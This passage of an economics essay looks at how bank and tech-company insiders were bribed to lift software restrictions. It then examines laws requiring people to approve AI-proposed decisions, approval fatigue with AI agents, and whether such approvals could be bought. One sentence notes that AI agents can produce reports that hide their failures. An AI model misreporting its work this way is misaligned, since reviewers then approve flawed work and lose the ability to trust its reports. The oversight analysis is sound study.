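Oscar Nunez-Flores, who worked at a TD Bank branch in New Jersey, charged about $500 to $2,500 per account. He helped move over $26 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *TD Bank Insider Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Colombian ATM Money Laundering Scheme*. Jhonnatan Steven Rodriguez, a TD Bank employee in Florida, sold accounts to people who later used many of them for check fraud. According to American Banker's *Former TD Bank employee pleads guilty to insider fraud*, he made about $37,601 from around 140 accounts, or about $270 each.

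Two bank employees in New York sold confidential customer information that criminals used to steal from those customers. Edward Low received at least $26,700. Cheungkin Lam received at least $155,000, according to FDIC OIG's *Bank Insider Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Fraud Schemes at Two Financial Institutions*. Both also helped falsify records at a second bank.

| Employee | What he sold | Bribes | Money moved or stolen | Bribes as a share |
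|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquino | Processing checks, leaving Sze out of reports | $11,000 | $92 million | 0.012% |
| Ayala | Accounts, cards, lifting restrictions | $6,000 | $5.5 million | 0.11% |
| Lam | Customers' information | $155,000 | $3.4 million | 4.5% |
| Low | Customers' information | $26,700 | $485,000 | 5.5% |

(Most of the bribe figures are minimums. Lam's figures include the scheme at the second bank, while Low's cover only TD.)

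### Guilty pleas and sentences

In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, file inaccurate cash reports and run an inadequate anti-money-laundering program. Its American parent company also pleaded guilty. Fortune (2024) reports that the combined penalties were $3.1 billion and that no American bank had pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy before. The bank also had to accept an outside monitor and a limit on its American assets.

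Sze pleaded guilty in February 2022 to charges that included bribing bank employees. The employees' cases came later. American Banker's *Ex-TD employee pleads guilty to helping move $26M to Colombia* reports that Rodriguez pleaded guilty in 2025 and that a court sentenced him that November to a year in prison and about $72,000 in restitution. Aquino, Nunez-Flores and Ayala pleaded guilty in January 2026, and Low in February. Lam pleaded guilty in May, the fifth former TD employee to do so in New Jersey's federal court that year, according to American Banker's *TD insider pleads guilty in $3.4M account fraud*.

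Ayala received two years in prison in June 2026. In July, Aquino received 46 months and Low 24 months, according to the IRS's *Two TD bank insiders sentenced to prison for facilitating money laundering, fraud* (2026). Aquino had taken about $11,000 in gift cards.

### How much the bribes explain

Prosecutors blamed weak monitoring as well as the bribes. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank's software checked only 8 percent of transactions by number and 26 percent by value. It skipped most checks and nearly all domestic electronic transfers between banks, leaving $18.3 trillion unmonitored. The bank added no new monitoring rules between 2014 and late 2022 and removed at least nine.

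One of the missing rules covered large cash deposits by businesses. The bank switched it off around 2011, intending to adjust and restore it, but left it off until 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice calculated that the rule would have produced 271 alerts on business accounts that Sze controlled.

Executives expected every department's budget to stay flat. The bank spent less on its American program against money laundering in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26 percent. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018. (The bank admitted only the facts in its plea agreements, and neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.)

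Many employees did report Sze. In late 2020 one branch manager asked his supervisors to act because his tellers were uncomfortable handling the transactions. The team that received these reports was short of staff, and in August 2020 a senior manager let it tell branches to stop reporting customers they had already reported, unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. Several employees took this to mean that the bank had accepted the risk, so no bribe was needed to stop them reporting.

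Not every false cash report required a bribe. Dozens of employees filed them, and the form already contained the account holder's details, so an employee who was careless or badly trained could leave Sze out just by not correcting the form.

A third network, which claimed to trade in jewelry and gold, moved about $123 million through TD between 2021 and 2023, apparently without bribes. Prosecutors did not allege that the network had bribed anyone, and they attributed the bank's late reporting to gaps in its monitoring. The bank's software produced no alerts on the account where the network deposited most of its cash.

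Even so, the false reports did damage that better software might not have prevented. The bank eventually reported about 70 percent of the Sze network's suspicious activity to the authorities. The U.S. Department of Justice says those reports left Sze out, but FinCEN found six that listed him, covering less than 10 percent of the illicit activity he conducted at the bank. The authorities therefore learned about most of the money but seldom who was behind it, and FinCEN says the false cash reports led investigators to spend time on the wrong people.

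If the missing rule had been on, analysts would have had 271 more alerts to check, but against reports with the wrong names. If the employees had been honest and nothing else had changed, investigators would probably have found Sze sooner. It is less clear that the bank would have stopped him, given how many warnings it ignored.

### Why the price was so low

A bribe falls between the least an employee will accept, which depends on his risk, and the most a criminal will pay, which depends on the criminal's alternatives. Both limits were low at TD Bank.

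TD had over 1,100 branches and about 27,000 employees, thousands of whom could take a deposit or open an account. These employees were in competition, so a teller who asked for $500 could lose the business to one a few streets away who would accept a $50 gift card. Sze also tried other banks, and said he took most of his money to TD because its rules were by far the most permissive. A bribe could buy little where employees would have handled the cash anyway.

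Employees also had little reason to think the bank would catch them. The bank did not identify the five employees who helped move money to Colombia until police arrested one of them in October 2023. An internal team had noticed the withdrawals there in 2019 and recommended looking for employees who might be involved. The bank adopted none of the team's recommendations over the next 18 months, partly because of their effect on the "customer experience."

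If an employee would pay $200,000 to avoid going to prison and losing his career, an $11,000 bribe is worth taking only when he thinks the chance of getting caught is below 5.5 percent. Aquino took his bribe in gift cards over about two years, so he may never have weighed the total against the risk. Someone who accepts a $50 card has already broken the rules, which makes it harder to refuse the next one.

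Finally, the employees had no stake in what the bank stood to lose. A teller who turned Sze away would have saved the bank part of its $3.1 billion in penalties but received none of that money. The bank advertised itself as America's most convenient, and the teller would also have had to deal with an angry customer.

The employees who sold customers' information got a much larger share of the money, but most of the difference may be because a launderer has to return most of the money to his clients and a thief doesn't. Lam's 4.5 percent is nearly 400 times Sze's 0.012 percent. But if Sze's fee was 1 percent, the gift cards amounted to 1.2 percent of his income, and Lam's share was only about four times as large. Helping with theft is also riskier, because customers notice when their money is gone.

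These prices come from people who got caught. Employees who hid their bribes better may have charged more, and prosecutors may not have found every payment.

A bank can make this kind of bribery harder by having software assign each request to a random employee, so a criminal can't keep going back to one who takes bribes. As in Madagascar's customs service, this works only if nobody can tamper with the assignment.

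### Bribed staff at Amazon, Meta and Coinbase

Technology companies also use software to block accounts and let staff lift the blocks. In September 2020 federal prosecutors in Seattle announced the indictment of six people accused of bribing Amazon staff on behalf of outside sellers. The prosecutors alleged that the defendants had paid over $100,000 to at least ten employees and contractors, who restored suspended sellers and products, among other favors. They valued the advantage to the sellers at more than $100 million. In 2022 a court sentenced one defendant, a former Amazon employee, to ten months in prison.

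The comparison with TD Bank is rough, because the $100 million is an estimate of how much the sellers gained, not how much money passed through their accounts. But the staff again received a tiny fraction of what their help was worth. Amazon also had many people who could do the same job, some of them support workers in India.

Staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had an internal system for helping people locked out of their accounts. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2022 that Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors over the previous year for misusing the system, some of whom had allegedly taken bribes worth thousands of dollars. Unlike Sze, a person locked out of his own account is entitled to what he asks for, so a bribe from him may be extortive. If a hijacker bribed the same employee for the same service, the bribe would be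 collusive.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had paid support workers outside the United States to copy customers' personal data. The criminals wanted to use the data to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them money. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet, but it refused to pay. The support workers sold information, as Lam and Low did, and had no power to approve transfers. Coinbase fired them and estimated the affair would cost it $180 million to $400 million, including repayments to customers.

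## Where a person must now approve what an AI proposes

At TD Bank, software flagged suspicious transactions and people decided what to do about them. Some laws now require a similar division of work when firms and governments use AI. For example, software may recommend firing a worker or refusing to pay for an operation, but a person has to make or confirm the decision. Many other oversight rules require only that someone be available to step in, so an action can go ahead without human approval.

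The approver may be an employee of the organization using the AI, a licensed professional, a public official or an outsider.

### Europe's two-person check

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what overseers are expected to do under the Act, including interpreting a system's output, guarding against relying on it too much, and overriding it when necessary.

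Most of Article 14 does not require a person to approve what an AI proposes. Under Article 14 alone, a bank could let software turn down a loan applicant, as long as someone at the bank could understand the decision and reverse it.

In the EU, nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification, such as a face on a street camera matched with a watch list, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

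Suppose each checker wrongly accepts one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in a hundred. But if both look at the same blurred photo after seeing the software's answer, they may make the same mistakes, and the second check will add little.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including biometric identification, and from August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

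### Dismissals in California

On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. From July 1, 2027, California employers may not rely "solely" on automated systems to discipline or fire someone, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. If an employer relies "primarily" on a system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The act does not define "primarily", so courts will probably have to define it.

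The reviewer can be a manager or someone in human resources. An earlier version of the bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), required the reviewer to investigate independently. The final law lets the reviewer rely on the same data that produced the software's output, which weakens the check. The committee's analysis mentions a software developer whose employer's system fired him and locked him out of the office because of an error in its data. He missed three weeks of paid work. A reviewer relying on the same data might have missed the error, which a call to his manager might have caught.

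The penalty is also small, at $500 for a violation according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). If a proper review takes four hours of a manager's time at $75 an hour, it costs $300. The penalty alone would then justify the review only if employers who skipped it had to pay at least 60 percent of the time. But the state's labor commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement, which may cost the employer much more.

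The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters sponsored the bill. The federation argued that employers were using software to make decisions about people's pay and jobs without oversight. It cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a résumé website, in which 60 percent of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals. A fifth of those managers let AI make final decisions without human input. The unions also want to protect jobs, and the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, described the new laws as a win against "AI taking over our jobs and workplaces" (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026).

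A business coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would raise costs, expose even the smallest employers to lawsuits, and discourage tools that could reduce bias. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, partly because it required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. The vetoed bill covered hiring, promotion and dismissals, for both employees and contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

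### Clinicians who must sign refusals

American health insurers often require "prior authorization", meaning they pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets their consent first. This is already an approval chokepoint. Washington State now also requires human approval when an insurer wants to refuse consent.

Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional may refuse a request on the ground that the care is not medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's history and the recommendation of the doctor who made the request. Software may approve requests on its own. The bill passed both chambers without a vote against it, and most of it took effect on June 11, 2026. (A survey of such laws by Mishal Khan (2026), *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital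 Age*, calls it HB 5395, but it is a Senate bill.)

This design saves reviewers' time. If an insurer receives 1,000 requests, software approves 900, and a clinician takes 15 minutes to review each of the rest, clinicians spend 25 hours on review instead of 250. Refusing a request also takes more of clinicians' time than approving it, which gives the insurer a reason to approve borderline requests.

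Washington's medical and hospital associations developed the bill with Proliance Surgeons, a surgeons' group, according to the medical association (WSMA, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, argued that only physicians should be able to deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026).

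The medical association also points out that insurers approve the vast majority of requests, and concludes that prior authorization mainly adds costs and delays. But a high approval rate doesn't prove this, since doctors may not request treatments they expect an insurer to refuse. Doctors and hospitals also earn more when insurers pay for more care, though that doesn't make their objections wrong.

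The clinician who signs a refusal may work for the insurer, which saves money by refusing. As a partial safeguard, the insurer must disclose the clinician's credentials and specialty to the patient and their doctor. The state insurance commissioner can also audit the insurer's policies for using AI.

Other states have similar laws. Arizona requires a licensed medical professional to make the final decision on denials. *New Arizona law bars AI from final say in denials* (Becker's) reports that the state's medical association supported the law because it wanted physicians to judge each patient's needs. From January 2027, anyone in Utah who reviews a refusal must use independent medical judgment, and insurers must publish how often they approve and deny requests, according to *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's). Texas went further in 2025 by banning the use of algorithms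 to deny health benefits, according to Khan's survey.

From January 2027, California's AB 1979, which the California Nurses Association sponsored, requires clinics and physicians to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgment whenever AI informs a patient's care. Newsom also signed a measure that prohibits lawyers from fully handing over to AI core work such as drafting briefs, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

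A clinician who must use independent judgment may still fear the consequences of disagreeing with the software. AB 2575 would have prohibited employers from retaliating against clinicians for following or ignoring it. The bill would also have stopped AI developers from escaping liability by arguing that the clinician should have overridden a bad recommendation. Madeleine Elish calls a worker who takes the blame for a system's failure a "moral crumple zone". Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought its standard of proof was impractical and the labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to apply it.

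### Judges and other officials

Virginia's HB 1642, passed in 2025, covers decisions including those on pretrial detention, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole. The Code of Virginia's *Section 19.2-11.14* (2025) requires the responsible judge or other official to make the decision, and lets a defendant raise any objection the law allows to the use of an AI tool's recommendation.

Khan treats this as one of the weakest forms of human review because the law requires only human "involvement". But the law also provides that the responsible official "shall" make the decision, which is a stronger requirement. Even so, a judge could comply while following the software's recommendation in every case, as long as he made the decision himself.

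WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025) reports that the bill's author, Delegate Cliff Hayes, argued that AI tools are often biased and opaque, and that human judgment must remain central when someone's liberty is at stake. The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025) reports that the National Court Reporters Association, whose members transcribe hearings, also approached the governor's office about the bill. Its members may worry that AI will replace them, but the law covers decisions rather than transcripts.

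### Who holds the approval

| Requirement | Who decides or approves | What needs a person | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Two people at the organization using the system | Acting on a remote biometric match | December 2027 |
| California SB 947 | A person the employer chooses | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on software | July 2027 |
| Washington SB 5395 | A licensed clinician | Refusing care as medically unnecessary | June 2026 |
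| California AB 1979 | A licensed clinician | Clinical judgments that AI informs | January 2027 |
| Virginia HB 1642 | A judge or other official | Decisions about criminal defendants and offenders | July 2025 |

None of these laws requires consent from anyone independent of both the government and the organization using the AI. The closest is an exemption in SB 947, which lets employers avoid the law's requirements for some workers covered by a union contract if the contract expressly waives those requirements and provides certain other protections. The employer needs the union's agreement to get the exemption, but the union doesn't approve individual dismissals.

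The approver often works for the organization that wants the approval, which affects how carefully he checks and whether anyone would need to bribe him. Khan cites researchers who dismiss keeping a human in the loop as "procedural theater", and warns that under some bills even a cursory review can exempt a business from disclosing its use of AI. She still thinks the stronger rules can offer workers important protection, particularly those that let them reject the software's recommendation.

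### Approval prompts from AI agents

People probably approve AI actions most often on a screen, without any law requiring it. An AI agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, such as finding a fault in a program, rewriting the code and testing the result. Developers commonly make agents pause for the user's approval before certain steps, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

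A user who must approve an AI agent's actions is both the person who wants the task done and the person meant to prevent harm. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce too much output, too quickly, for users to review properly. Users who face one prompt after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve.

Suppose an agent pauses for approval 60 times a day and each proposed action takes five minutes to check properly. The user would spend five hours a day on checks, which might be longer than the task would take by hand. If he instead glances at each prompt for five seconds, he spends five minutes a day, and the log records the same 60 human approvals as if he had checked each action properly.

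The gap grows when one organization runs many agents. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each agent needed one approval an hour, and each approval took two minutes, the work would keep 1,000 people constantly busy. Requiring approval for only one in a hundred of these actions would cut that to ten people. But someone has to decide which actions need approval, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do.

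The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that keeping a human in the loop is often impractical. It also reports that by early 2026 agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. If agents do more work between approval prompts, users see fewer prompts but have more to read before answering each one.

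Reviewers cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Agents can also produce reports that hide their failures, so a reviewer who reads only the report may approve work he would have rejected if he had inspected it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over time, because people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to check it. Their position paper reports no new experiment, and some of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from developers' own accounts, so it can't show how quickly people who supervise agents lose those skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training reviewers to recognize fatigue, rotating them, and designing agents to slow users down at important moments. Each of these takes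 more of reviewers' time, so an organization that adopts them will need more reviewers or fewer approvals.

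## Whether approvals of AI actions would be bought

There appears to be no documented case of someone bribing a person to approve an action proposed by an AI system, and no study measuring how often this happens. Several of the laws that require human approval have not yet taken effect. The argument that such approvals would be bought therefore relies on analogy with permits, licenses and bank controls. The closest cases are those of TD Bank and Amazon employees who took money to lift restrictions imposed by software, but that software had blocked actions rather than proposed them. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Germany's information-security office and two outside researchers, lists bribery among the threats to human oversight.

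### More requests than people can check

A firm can run more agents by buying more computing power, but it can't add experienced people to check them as quickly. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predict that income will shift toward what they call a "scarce verifier class". In their model, the cost of checking a task is

c = wt/S,

where w is the checker's wage, t is the time before a mistake would show, and S is the checker's experience. A programming error may show at once and a bad investment only after years, during which the checker remains answerable for it. Experience makes checking quicker, but a check still gets more expensive if wages rise faster than speed. If a checker with four times the experience works four times as fast but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much.

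A shortage of approvals creates a rent. Suppose an office can check 40 requests a day, and the value of same-day approval to applicants is spread evenly between 0 and 100. If agents send in 80 requests, 40 of them are worth more than 50, so the office could charge 50 for each place. If agents send in 400, 40 are worth more than 90, so it could charge 90. The office's possible income rises from 2,000 to 3,600 a day, although its staff do no more work.

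The concern that approvals would be bought assumes that applicants need them. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to skip checks that cost more than they are worth to the firm, especially where the penalty for failure is small. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) treats too little checking as less certain. In its model, more checking by every firm pushes up wages, which reduces the return on checking. Each owner ignores this effect, so owners may even buy too much checking. Neither paper has data on approvers. Whether firms would choose to check matters less where the law requires a signature, because a firm then has to get one whatever it thinks the check is worth.

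Faster work can also increase the loss from delay. A clerk who produces 40 units an hour loses 40 by waiting an hour for an approval, while a group of agents that produces 2,000 an hour loses 2,000. The agents lose much less if they can do other tasks while they wait.

Some tasks will need consent from several people, such as a budget holder, a lawyer and a security officer. If each demands a payment, the payments could add up, as they do when a business needs several permits in sequence. Unless the firm requires an agent to get consent first, the agent may also order materials before asking. This creates a risk of hold-up, because the approver could demand a payment knowing that a refusal could waste the money already spent.

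Few people may be able to tell whether an approver decided honestly. *The Institutional Window* (2026) argues that a client who receives good work from an engineer or a radiologist can't tell whether that person could still catch the AI's mistakes. It cites a study of doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, 28.4 percent of the time before they started using AI and 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the drop. If approvers lose skill in this way, fewer of their colleagues will recognize a bad approval, and an approver who took a bribe can more easily claim that he made a mistake.

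### Lawful income from a signature

Approvers may be able to profit from a shortage of approvers without taking bribes. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) gives examples of work that needs a human signature even if AI does the analysis, such as a physician's diagnosis, an accountant's certificate or an engineer's stamp on structural plans. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that AI will create rents in such professions because it makes the work much cheaper to do, while the limited supply of licensed people keeps the price up.

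If an engineer charges 2,000 for a report that takes 20 hours, he earns 100 an hour. If AI cuts the work to two hours and the fee stays the same, he earns 1,000 an hour. But he and his competitors can now each sign ten times as many reports, which should bring the fee down. Lovén's rents will last only if demand for reports grows about as fast as the number engineers can sign, or if something limits that number, such as each engineer's liability for mistakes.

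Some American nurses already pay for a doctor's signature. In New York, nurse practitioners, who can diagnose and treat patients, need a written agreement with a collaborating physician until they have 3,600 hours of experience, according to the New York State Education Department. *NP Collaborative Practice Agreements* (2026), a guide for employers by the vendor DirectShifts, says that most such arrangements in the United States cost $500 to $1,200 a month. If a nurse practitioner took two years to work 3,600 hours, she or her employer would pay $12,000 to $28,800. Only part of this is rent, since the physician may spend real time on the arrangement.

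Research on licensed occupations suggests that requiring AI approvers to hold a license could benefit existing approvers more than new ones. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2023) compared occupations that some states license and others don't. They estimate that licensing an occupation raises wages by 15 percent and reduces employment by 29 percent, but that the higher wages make up for only about 60 percent of what the required training costs workers. A new approver might therefore gain nothing from the license. People already doing the job would gain if the government exempted them from the training, as governments often do.

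Kleiner and Soltas also found that licensing reduced the total benefit to workers and consumers by about 12 percent. But this result doesn't apply to doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. Kleiner and Soltas's estimates suggest that licensing does more good than harm in such occupations, because consumers value the training more. Licensing AI approvers could be worthwhile if the license required skills that let them catch dangerous mistakes.

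The size of the rent would depend partly on how many people could get the license. According to figures quoted in Conversable Economist (2026), the number of first-year places at traditional American medical schools rose by 34 percent between 1980 and 2025, while the population grew by 50 percent and the number of people over 80 nearly tripled. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for every place. If governments limited the number of AI approvers in the same way while agents multiplied, the approvers' fees could rise a great deal without anyone breaking the law.

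*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) predicts that human approval will become a permanent, legally required part of many jobs. Approvers who earn a rent would have a reason to lobby for this requirement, even where the checks had stopped being useful.

### Why many approvers would have little to sell

If an employee demands 500 to approve the work of his own employer's AI agent, his manager can give the approval request to someone else. The employer also has no reason to bribe him to approve something harmful, because it can tell him to sign and replace him if he refuses. For the same reason, he may be a poor check on his employer.

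When several approvers can grant the same approval, they compete, which keeps bribes low. But competition also lowers the bribes for improper approvals, as it did at TD Bank, so it protects honest applicants better than it protects the public.

Software can record who approved each request, what was on their screen and how long they looked at it. Catalini and colleagues expect records that nobody can secretly alter to make checking cheaper. Such a record could reveal that an employee approved 300 orders from the same supplier after looking at each for two seconds, but it wouldn't reveal a bribe if the employee had opened every document and waited ten minutes before signing.

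Some approvers have no real power to sell. Nobody needs to bribe an approver who never refuses, but such an approver doesn't protect anyone either. The practitioner's blog tianpan.co (2026) treats a refusal rate of about zero as a sign that the check is ineffective. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a person in the loop may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it.

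### Who would pay

The employer has no reason to bribe its own approver, but outsiders may.

| Approver | Who might pay him | What the payment would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who signs purchases or loans | The supplier or borrower | Approval of the deal |
| Manager who reviews dismissals | The worker | A refusal to confirm the dismissal |
| Insurer's clinician who reviews denials | The patient, doctor or hospital | A refusal to confirm the denial |
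| Judge or other official | The person the decision affects, or an opponent | A favorable decision |
| Outside inspector | The firm that uses the AI | Approval of the firm's own action |
| User who approves his own agent's actions | Someone who gains at another person's expense | An action that harms somebody else |

Approvers can sell refusals as well as approvals. A worker whom the software recommends firing may pay a manager to overrule it, and if the software was wrong, that bribe is extortive.

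A user who spends his own money has little opportunity to sell his approval, because a seller who pays him 50 to approve a purchase of 500 has in effect given him a discount. The payment is a bribe if the user is spending his employer's money.

An outside inspector is harder for a firm to pressure than an employee, because the firm can't dismiss him. But the firm has to persuade him, and a bribe is one way to do it. Governments that want independent approval of AI actions would therefore have to guard against bribes that firms have no reason to pay their own staff.

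### What a supplier would pay for a signature

At a manufacturing firm, an AI agent compares suppliers and proposes one, and an employee has to sign before the order goes out. The signature is worth 50,000 to the supplier. The goods are overpriced, so an honest, careful employee would refuse to sign. If the firm caught the employee who signs taking a bribe, he would lose 100,000 in pay and fines.

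With a 1 percent chance of detection, taking a bribe costs the approver 1,000 on average, so any payment between 1,000 and 50,000 can benefit both sides. With a 20 percent chance, he needs at least 20,000, so payments between 20,000 and 50,000 can still benefit both. The chance of detection would have to exceed 50 percent to rule out a deal.

If discovery would also cost the supplier 200,000 in fines and lost business, the supplier will pay at most 48,000 when the chance of detection is 1 percent. At 20 percent it will pay at most 10,000, which is less than the 20,000 the employee needs, so there is no bribe. With penalties on both sides, any chance of detection above about 17 percent is enough to prevent the bribe.

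The bribe is worth less to the supplier if the employee is careless. If he would refuse only one in ten bad proposals, paying him raises the supplier's chance of approval from 90 to 100 percent, which is worth 5,000. After allowing for its own risk, the supplier will pay at most 3,000 if the chance of detection is 1 percent, and nothing if it is 20 percent. A firm that trains its staff to catch every bad proposal makes them more tempting to bribe, so it also needs to watch them more closely.

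The employee could also demand money from the supplier with the best goods. If complaining to a manager costs that supplier 300 and is sure to work, it won't pay the 1,000 the employee needs. But if the manager can't judge the goods and sides with the employee half the time, complaining gains the supplier only 24,700 on average, so it would pay up to 25,300 to secure the full gain of 50,000, leaving aside any penalty for paying.

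Agents may also split purchases into many small orders. Suppose the supplier's gain of 50,000 came from 50 orders worth 1,000 each, and each bribe carried a separate 1 percent chance of detection. The employee would want at least 1,000 per order, which is the supplier's whole gain. A regular payment covering all 50 orders would be more attractive. If it carried a 10 percent chance of detection in total, the employee would accept 10,000. Bribes for fast, routine approvals may therefore resemble Sze's gift cards to tellers more than separate payments for each decision.

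### Comparing the safeguards

| Design | Demands for money from honest applicants | Bribes for bad approvals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Little effect | Harder to arrange in advance | Loses specialist knowledge |
| Official fee for faster service | Replaces some bribes with a fee | No effect | Gives the office a reason to slow ordinary service |
| Deadline, then a second approver | Weakens the threat of delay | Little effect | More staff |
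| Second review of a random sample | Can expose wrongful refusals | Raises the chance of detection | Experts' time |
| Pay from an independent source | Little effect | Stops the payer from rewarding bad approvals through wages or fees | Someone else has to fund it |

If a firm assigns approvals to employees at random, a supplier who wants to arrange a bribe in advance has to approach many of them. If each has a 10 percent chance of reporting the offer, a supplier who approaches all 20 has an 88 percent chance of being reported. But an employee who knows about steel may then have to judge a cleaning contract. The firm can avoid this by choosing at random among only the five employees who know the product, but the risk to a supplier who approaches all of them is then 41 percent. The firm also has to protect the assignment software, since customs staff in Madagascar got around theirs.

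A fee for faster service works only if the office doesn't profit from delay. Suppose an office receives 100 requests a day, a one-day wait costs applicants between 0 and 100, spread evenly, and the fee to skip the wait is 80. The 20 applicants who would lose more than 80 by waiting pay the fee, and the office collects 1,600. If the office stretches the wait to two days, doubling each applicant's loss, 60 applicants pay and it collects 4,800. Sending the money to a separate budget removes this incentive, though approvers may still take bribes to process requests faster than the official fast lane does.

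Approval deadlines are easier to abuse with AI agents, because an agent can produce many requests with little effort. If an office can check 40 requests a day and automatically approves anything it hasn't checked within a day, someone can send 400 and get most of them through unexamined. Automatic refusal is safer but lets an approver block a request by ignoring it. Passing late requests to a second approver avoids both problems, as long as that approver has time to check them.

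A second review of a random sample of signed orders does most to prevent the supplier's bribe. If reviewers recognize a bought approval 80 percent of the time, checking a quarter of all signed orders gives them a 20 percent chance of catching one. With 1,000 orders a month and an hour per review, that takes 250 hours a month. If only 100 of those orders are large enough to be worth a bribe, checking a quarter of them takes 25 hours. Suppliers could respond by splitting large orders, so the firm would need to add up each supplier's orders before deciding which ones to check.

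Catalini and colleagues think reviewers will inevitably have to sample as agents multiply. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends using automated monitoring to find the cases that need human judgment, while leaving the decision with a named person. Using a second AI system to do the review would be cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it may miss the same problems as the first.

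A government agency could also test the AI system as a whole. Caputo argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that agencies could reuse such tests across many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. Fewer requests might then need a person's approval. But testing the software can't show whether someone bribed the employee who approves its proposals, so the agency would still have to check a sample of those approvals.

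Paying approvers independently helps most when their employer gains from bad decisions. For example, a common fund could pay an insurer's clinician, as one paid pollution auditors in Gujarat, but a hospital could still bribe him to overturn denials. Independent pay would help even less with the purchasing employee, whose employer already wants him to refuse overpriced goods.

Employers can also pay approvers to check carefully. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a model in which workers check AI output more when their employer rewards the checking it can observe, though the effect depends on the workers' abilities. The reward has to depend on the effort put into the check, since paying for each approval would encourage carelessness and paying for each refusal would encourage demands for money. Even then, an approver could check an order thoroughly, collect the reward,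 and still take a bribe from the supplier to sign it.
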